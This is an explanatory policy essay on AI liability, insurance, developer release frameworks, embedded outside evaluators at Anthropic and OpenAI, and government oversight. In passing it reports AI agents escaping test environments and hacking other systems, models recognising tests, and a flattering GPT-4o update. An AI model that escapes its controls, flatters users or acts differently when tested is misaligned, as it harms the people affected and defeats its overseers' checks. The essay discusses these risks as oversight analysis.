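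Most such cases never reach a jury. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) covers a September 2026 settlement over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023. The terms are secret. A settlement pays the victims sooner, but it keeps evidence about the system from other drivers. In the Benavides case, the victims' lawyers had to hire an expert to recover crash data from the car's computer after Tesla said it couldn't find the data.

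### What California did about the names

In 2022, California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers in advertising that used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". A regulator can bring a case like this without a crash or an injured person who relied on the advertising, so it avoids the obstacle that defeated the misrepresentation claim in Florida.

An administrative judge agreed with the DMV in late 2025 and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV accepted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving", and it stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. In February 2026 the DMV said this was enough, so Tesla avoided the suspension.

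It is less clear how many people the names misled. NHTSA concluded that "Autopilot" may lead drivers to trust the system too much. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought that the car could drive itself. At that rate, a fleet of a million cars would have 70,000 drivers with this dangerous belief. The survey would have missed people like McGee, who knew that the car couldn't drive itself but expected it to save him from his own mistakes.

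Buyers who want their money back also face the problem of proving that they relied on the company's claims. Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to break up class actions over its self-driving claims, arguing that nobody has proved that every buyer saw the statement at issue (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*).

### Europe's new rules on defective software

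The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly includes software, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

Liability under the directive is strict, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. A company can't escape this standard by persuading buyers to expect little, because it doesn't depend on what they actually expect. According to the directive's preamble, warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

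An injured patient would have trouble proving that a triage program was defective, because the vendor holds the test results and the code. The directive deals with this in two ways:

- Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective.
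- The court also presumes a defect if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient has to show only that a defect was likely.

The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, so a careful vendor has good reason to keep records. It may need them to show that its program was safe.

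Under the old law, a maker could generally escape liability by showing that a product had no defect when it went on sale. That defence no longer works if the defect came from an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The vendor would be responsible for the update that raised missed emergencies from one to four per thousand, even if the original program was sound. It can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence.

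The directive also treats shared blame differently from Florida law. If a defect and a third party's carelessness together cause an injury, the maker owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover some of it from the third party. Under that rule, and on the Florida jury's findings, Tesla would have owed all $129 million instead of a third of it. But European courts usually award much less for the same injury, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

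The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not provide compensation for an applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Member states have until December 9 to write the new rules into national law. A directive can't normally impose duties on private companies by itself, so victims in a country that misses the deadline must rely on its existing law. Judges there must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

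### When looking for danger makes a company easier to sue

Since punitive damages depend on what a company knew, it may prefer not to find out about flaws in its product. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a product has a flaw, and a flawed product has a 50% chance of causing an accident that does $10 million of harm. A $100,000 test would reveal the flaw, and a $1 million repair would cut the chance of an accident to 10%. If an accident happens anyway, a jury that learns the company knew about the flaw will make it pay $50 million instead of $10 million.

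| | Expected cost to everyone | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $1 million | $1 million |
| Test, and repair any flaw | $0.5 million | $1.3 million |

Testing would halve the total expected cost, but the company does better by staying ignorant.

There is some evidence that jurors do penalise this kind of care. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi asked nearly 500 people eligible for jury service to judge car companies that had declined to make a safety improvement. They tended to punish a company more if it had first weighed the cost of the improvement against the lives it would save. The cases were hypothetical, with no opposing lawyers or discussion among jurors, so real verdicts may differ.

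The Benavides case supports this worry only in part. The German survey that Tesla had paid for became evidence against Tesla, and so did its log of McGee's misuse. But the most damaging warning came from the NTSB, and Tesla would have received it even if it had tested less.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues note in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* that lawyers will use a safety case after an accident to work out where the risk arose. They argue that someone who diligently assessed risks and followed good practice should have a defence if liability depends on fault. That defence doesn't help under strict liability, where the company may owe compensation however careful it was. Engineers also haven't agreed on what good practice is for machine learning.

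One response is to punish companies for deliberate ignorance. If the jury would also award $50 million against a company that should have run the test but didn't, skipping the test would cost the company an expected $5 million, so it would run the test.

Another is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some legal consequences if it behaves in a specified way. If the company in the example would owe only $10 million after testing and repairing, its expected cost would fall to $0.5 million. Florida's Supreme Court did something similar in 1986, when it cited a carmaker's testing and corrections as a reason to reject punitive damages. American federal courts generally bar victims from using a repair made after an accident to prove the product was defective. A 2005 law lets hospitals report errors to patient-safety organisations and keeps most of those reports from being used as evidence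 in lawsuits.

A safe harbour has to depend on fixing the danger. If companies could qualify just by filing documents, the safe harbour would protect careless firms that write good reports. It should also let victims claim ordinary compensation, so that the company still pays for the harm.

Mandatory reporting is another approach to the problem, because it stops a company from keeping quiet about crashes and holds its competitors to the same rule. It works well for events that are easy to define, such as collisions, but less well for an engineer's suspicion that a model's assessments are wrong for some patients. A strict duty to report suspicions might lead companies to stop writing them down.

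### When the blame falls on the person nearby

Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for an AI system's errors. A doctor may be liable for following a program's bad advice or for rejecting its good advice, yet the doctor didn't build the program and may be unable to tell which advice is bad.

One example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. The NTSB blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and for failing to guard against drivers becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

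Blaming the operator can make a system look safer than it is. If a hospital records each emergency its AI program misses as a nurse's failure to overrule the program, its figures will make the program look good and the nurses look careless. The vendor will then have less reason to fix the program, and other hospitals will have less reason to doubt it.

Operators are sometimes at fault, though. McGee had ignored dozens of prompts, and drivers would have less reason to watch the road if they were never held responsible. It makes more sense to divide the blame according to what each party could have known and done, as the Florida jury tried to do.

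Once the main provisions of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 take effect, the person in the driver's seat won't face prosecution for how an approved car behaves while it drives itself. The company behind the system will be answerable instead. In contrast, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would shield AI developers from many civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided that the developers publish certain technical documents. Those documents might help a hospital choose a program, but they wouldn't help a nurse tell which of its labels are wrong.

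### Firms that can't pay, and insurers that won't

Liability can't deter a company from risking more than it owns. If a start-up with $20 million caused $500 million of harm, it could pay for at most 4% of the damage, and its victims would go mostly uncompensated. This limit makes an early launch look much cheaper to the start-up than it is.

Compulsory insurance helps with both problems, because the start-up has to pay for its risk in advance. If the chance of the accident is 1% a year, full cover would cost at least $5 million a year, while the expected loss without insurance is $200,000. An insurer that can charge less for safer systems also gives the start-up a reason to prove that its system is safe. But the required amount must match the possible harm. California requires companies with driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, about a fiftieth of the Benavides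 verdict.

Insurance can also get money to victims before anyone settles who was at fault. Under a British law from 2018, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer has to pay the people who were injured. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was defective.

Insurers disagree about whether they can judge AI risks. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI tool's performance drops below an agreed level. Other insurers have been withdrawing. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses written by the data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general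 business policies. W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader clause, which excludes any use of AI, for some policies that protect professionals and company directors.

Insurers' caution is understandable. They normally rely on having many customers whose accidents happen independently, but a bad update could make the same triage program fail in a thousand hospitals on the same day. They also have few past claims to base a price on, and the software keeps changing. An exclusion is therefore weak evidence that a system is dangerous, since the insurer may be unable to tell.

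Exclusions can also mislead buyers. A hospital might assume that its ordinary policy covers AI because it has always covered software. If the policy excludes generative AI, it might still pay for a mistake by a triage program that only sorts patients, but not for one by a chatbot that drafts discharge letters.

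## Who decides whether a general-purpose AI model is ready for release?

In most cases the developer decides whether a general-purpose model is ready for release. It chooses the tests, sets the limits, judges whether the model is within them and publishes the results. In late 2026 outside evaluators gained much closer access to two leading developers, and the European Union can now act against a dangerous model. But a developer doesn't need approval from either before releasing a model.

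### Why readiness is hard to define here

The triage program's readiness depended on the system, its use, its operating domain and a limit. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, because the same model drafts discharge letters, tutors children and looks for flaws in banking software. Its operating domain isn't fixed either, because people use it in hospitals and at home, in dozens of languages, for purposes the developer never thought of.

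Even the system being assessed is hard to define. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who points out that a model's abilities depend on the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A customer can therefore make a model more capable than it was when the developer tested it. Developers also release a new version every few months, so a model can be replaced before a four-month assessment of it is finished.

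Rare faults matter when a model has many users. Suppose a model has 500 million weekly users and gives dangerous advice to one in a million of them each week. That is 500 people a week, but a test with 10,000 simulated users would have a 99% chance of missing the problem.

Developers have responded by listing the harms a model must not cause instead of the uses it is fit for. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This makes the decision manageable, but a model can pass and still be unready for much of what people do with it. For example, the GPT-4o update that flattered its users did not cross any of the framework's thresholds.

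### From the first test to the system card

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a set of rules for deciding what to do as models become more dangerous. The details differ, but a release goes through similar steps at all three.

The company tests the model for dangerous abilities during training and again before release. The tests cover whether it could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. Outside specialists do some of the testing. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged external tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems.

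The company then compares the results with its thresholds. OpenAI has two for each type of danger. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, and it then needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and sets earlier alert points so that a model doesn't pass a threshold unnoticed between tests.

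Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one, because they may not have found the right way to bring it out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed stronger safeguards, but it added them as a precaution rather than hold the model back.

Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, separate programs that screen questions and answers, and security to stop anyone stealing the model. Testers try to get around them. The people who then decide whether the model is ready all work for the company or sit on a board that oversees it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, senior executives decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At Google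 DeepMind, a corporate governance body has to accept the safety case for a model that has reached a critical level.

Finally, the company publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, safeguards and known problems. The GPT-5.5 card mentions feedback from nearly 200 partners who used the model before release, according to an excerpt on ConductAtlas. Developers usually publish the card on the day of release, so outsiders can check the reasoning only after the decision. In 2025, Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card about three weeks after the model first became available, and said the early version had been experimental.

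Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports on the danger from its models as a whole. An early trial of the format, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". It noted that the company's framework had until then mainly dealt with people misusing models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August 2026 edition, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of these reports but now finds them valuable, because Anthropic reveals alarming things that it did not have to disclose. His praise assumes that the company isn't leaving out the most alarming things, and readers can't check whether it is.

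Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But each developer still writes its own framework and can change it.

### Clauses for when rivals are less careful

All three frameworks allow for the possibility that competitors won't take the same precautions.

- OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, and make sure that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
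- Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.
- Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 to separate what it will do regardless of others from stronger measures that it recommends for everyone. It dropped an earlier promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It would still consider a delay if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

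There is a good argument for such clauses where the danger is misuse. A terrorist needs only one unguarded model, so once a rival has released one, a second adds little danger. A careful company that still holds back loses its customers without protecting many people.

The argument is much weaker for accidents caused by the models themselves. If two companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping its controls and doing serious damage, the chance that at least one does so is about 2%, so one company's carelessness is no reason for the other to accept more risk. The clauses also let a company judge its rivals' safeguards when it may know little about them and stands to gain by finding them inadequate. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is useful because outsiders would at least know that the limit had moved.

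### What METR could see at Anthropic

Release is also late to start looking for danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, which arose earlier in development. Much of the risk depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which a test of the model alone can't reveal. Models also increasingly show signs of recognising tests, which makes the results less reliable.

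In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. It also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

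Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, desks in its offices and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. METR publishes its own findings, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require redactions in categories defined in advance, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

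METR published its first major assessment under close access on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

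Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the top, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information could help other developers move faster, and includes a table of important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI development could increase the danger the assessment was meant to examine, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR on much of the reasoning.

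The close access showed that Anthropic's public statement was near its best guess but left out most of the uncertainty it had shared with its evaluators. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said privately that the speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

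METR also disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company's models were to a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, it published one review of the text it had received and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Publishing both lets readers see what the company changed after an outsider had read its argument. METR's public disagreement is some evidence of its independence, though it still depends on Anthropic for access.

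### Narrower terms at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access to his company too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations, each with a particular task.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, tests and internal use | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
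| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

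Assessors still get considerable access. OpenAI says that, depending on the task, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and will be able to read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, but Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

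OpenAI can redact more than Anthropic can. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, which could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and both assessors may explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a body with authority over the company will see evidence withheld from the public.

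OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a security hole, because attackers could use an early report. But if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime, customers will rely on it without knowing about a fault that the company and its assessors have already found.

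Critics say Altman hasn't kept his promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that assessors can talk freely only to employees on an approved list and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The limit on conversations is serious because an assessor who only reads documents could miss employees' doubts. When OpenAI tested the flattering GPT-4o update, its own testers had doubts that the test results did not reflect.

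Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but considers it a retreat from the promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. METR's assessment of Anthropic and Transluce's of OpenAI involve no fee, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in certification. But both developers can end their arrangements, and neither has agreed to let an evaluator stop a release.

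### What governments can require

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those with the most powerful models have to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

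The first major test of these powers may involve unreleased models. Reuters reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could use its powers only after some of the danger had already arisen.

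The United States has no equivalent federal law. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, compares three proposals before Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much a developer would have to show before release.

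| | What happens before release | Who would have to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer assesses and reduces the risks, without needing approval | The developer must be able to show that it did the work; the Commission has to find a reason to intervene |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The developer needs federal approval for an advanced model | The developer has to satisfy the regulator |
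| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government evaluates models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | In effect, the government would have to establish that a model is dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside the company | The government could gather its own evidence; developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people |

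The SAFE AI draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and developers could replace their models several times in that period.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3. If a law required a developer to pause at a speed-up of two, a regulator that had to prove the limit had been passed would probably fail, and so would a developer that had to prove it was still below the limit.

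### The arguments over approval before release

The main case for requiring approval is that a developer gains from an early launch while other people bear much of the harm, and competition discourages caution. A required review would apply to rivals too, so a careful company would have less reason to use its escape clause. The developer also holds most of the evidence, so it can show that a model is safe more easily than a regulator can discover from outside that it is dangerous.

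Whether a review is worth the delay depends partly on how likely it is to catch a dangerous model. Suppose the review takes eight weeks, and having the new model instead of the old one is worth $50 million a week to the public. Waiting then costs $400 million. If a dangerous model would do $20 billion of harm and the review catches half of such models, the review is worthwhile when the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 4% (400 million divided by half of 20 billion). If it catches only one in twenty, the chance has to exceed 40%.

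The value of requiring approval before release also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. If withdrawing it quickly would limit the harm to $4 billion, a review that catches half of dangerous models is worthwhile only when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 20%. Approval therefore makes more sense for a model that anyone can download than for one that runs only on the developer's computers. It also makes more sense for sudden, irreversible harms than for bad advice that a company can correct.

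Opponents can reasonably doubt that a regulator would catch half the problems. Few people know how to assess these models, and METR was still very uncertain about a single question after eleven weeks of close access. Officials may also learn to delay approvals, as drug regulators have, so a model that helps doctors or improves software security could arrive months late.

A regulator can also judge a product more easily for a stated use, as with medical devices, than for every use. It could keep the task manageable by reviewing models only for severe harms, as the companies do under their frameworks, and leaving hospitals and their regulators to decide whether a model is ready for triage. The cost of a review would still burden small developers more, and people could still download models from countries that don't require one.

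A more basic objection is that approval before release wouldn't cover the models a company uses internally, and unreleased models have already caused serious incidents. A developer might also keep using a model to build its successor while waiting for approval, so the delay would protect the public less than it seemed to. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI draft, would address this better than a review at the end, as long as someone could act on their findings.

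### When the customer wants more than the developer will allow

In a dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026, Anthropic said that its own system wasn't ready. Developers usually want to persuade customers that their systems are ready.

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, and the department used its model, Claude, on classified networks. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to be able to use the model for all lawful purposes.

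Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a statement on February 26. He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that the company would not knowingly provide a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He did not object to such weapons on principle, and said they might prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

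The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. But he said the department would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

Both sides therefore denied any immediate wish to use Claude in this way, and the department did not publicly argue that the model was reliable enough. They disagreed about who should decide. The department had a good argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should set military policy within the law, and that commanders can't stop to negotiate with a vendor during a crisis. Anthropic had a good argument too, since a developer knows more than its customer about how its model fails, and no law set a reliability standard for models that control weapons. As with the triage program, a system that is ready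 for use when a person checks its output may be far from ready to run unchecked.

On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from military contracts. Anthropic sued in March. On March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. Anthropic therefore remained barred from Defense Department contracts but could work with other agencies. In September it signed the White House accord on outside evaluation.

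The department could have protected its right to decide by buying from someone else. Punishing Anthropic went further and may discourage other developers from telling the government that a system isn't ready.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within a day of Trump's order. It later added language prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. OpenAI said its contract bars the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. The department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it.
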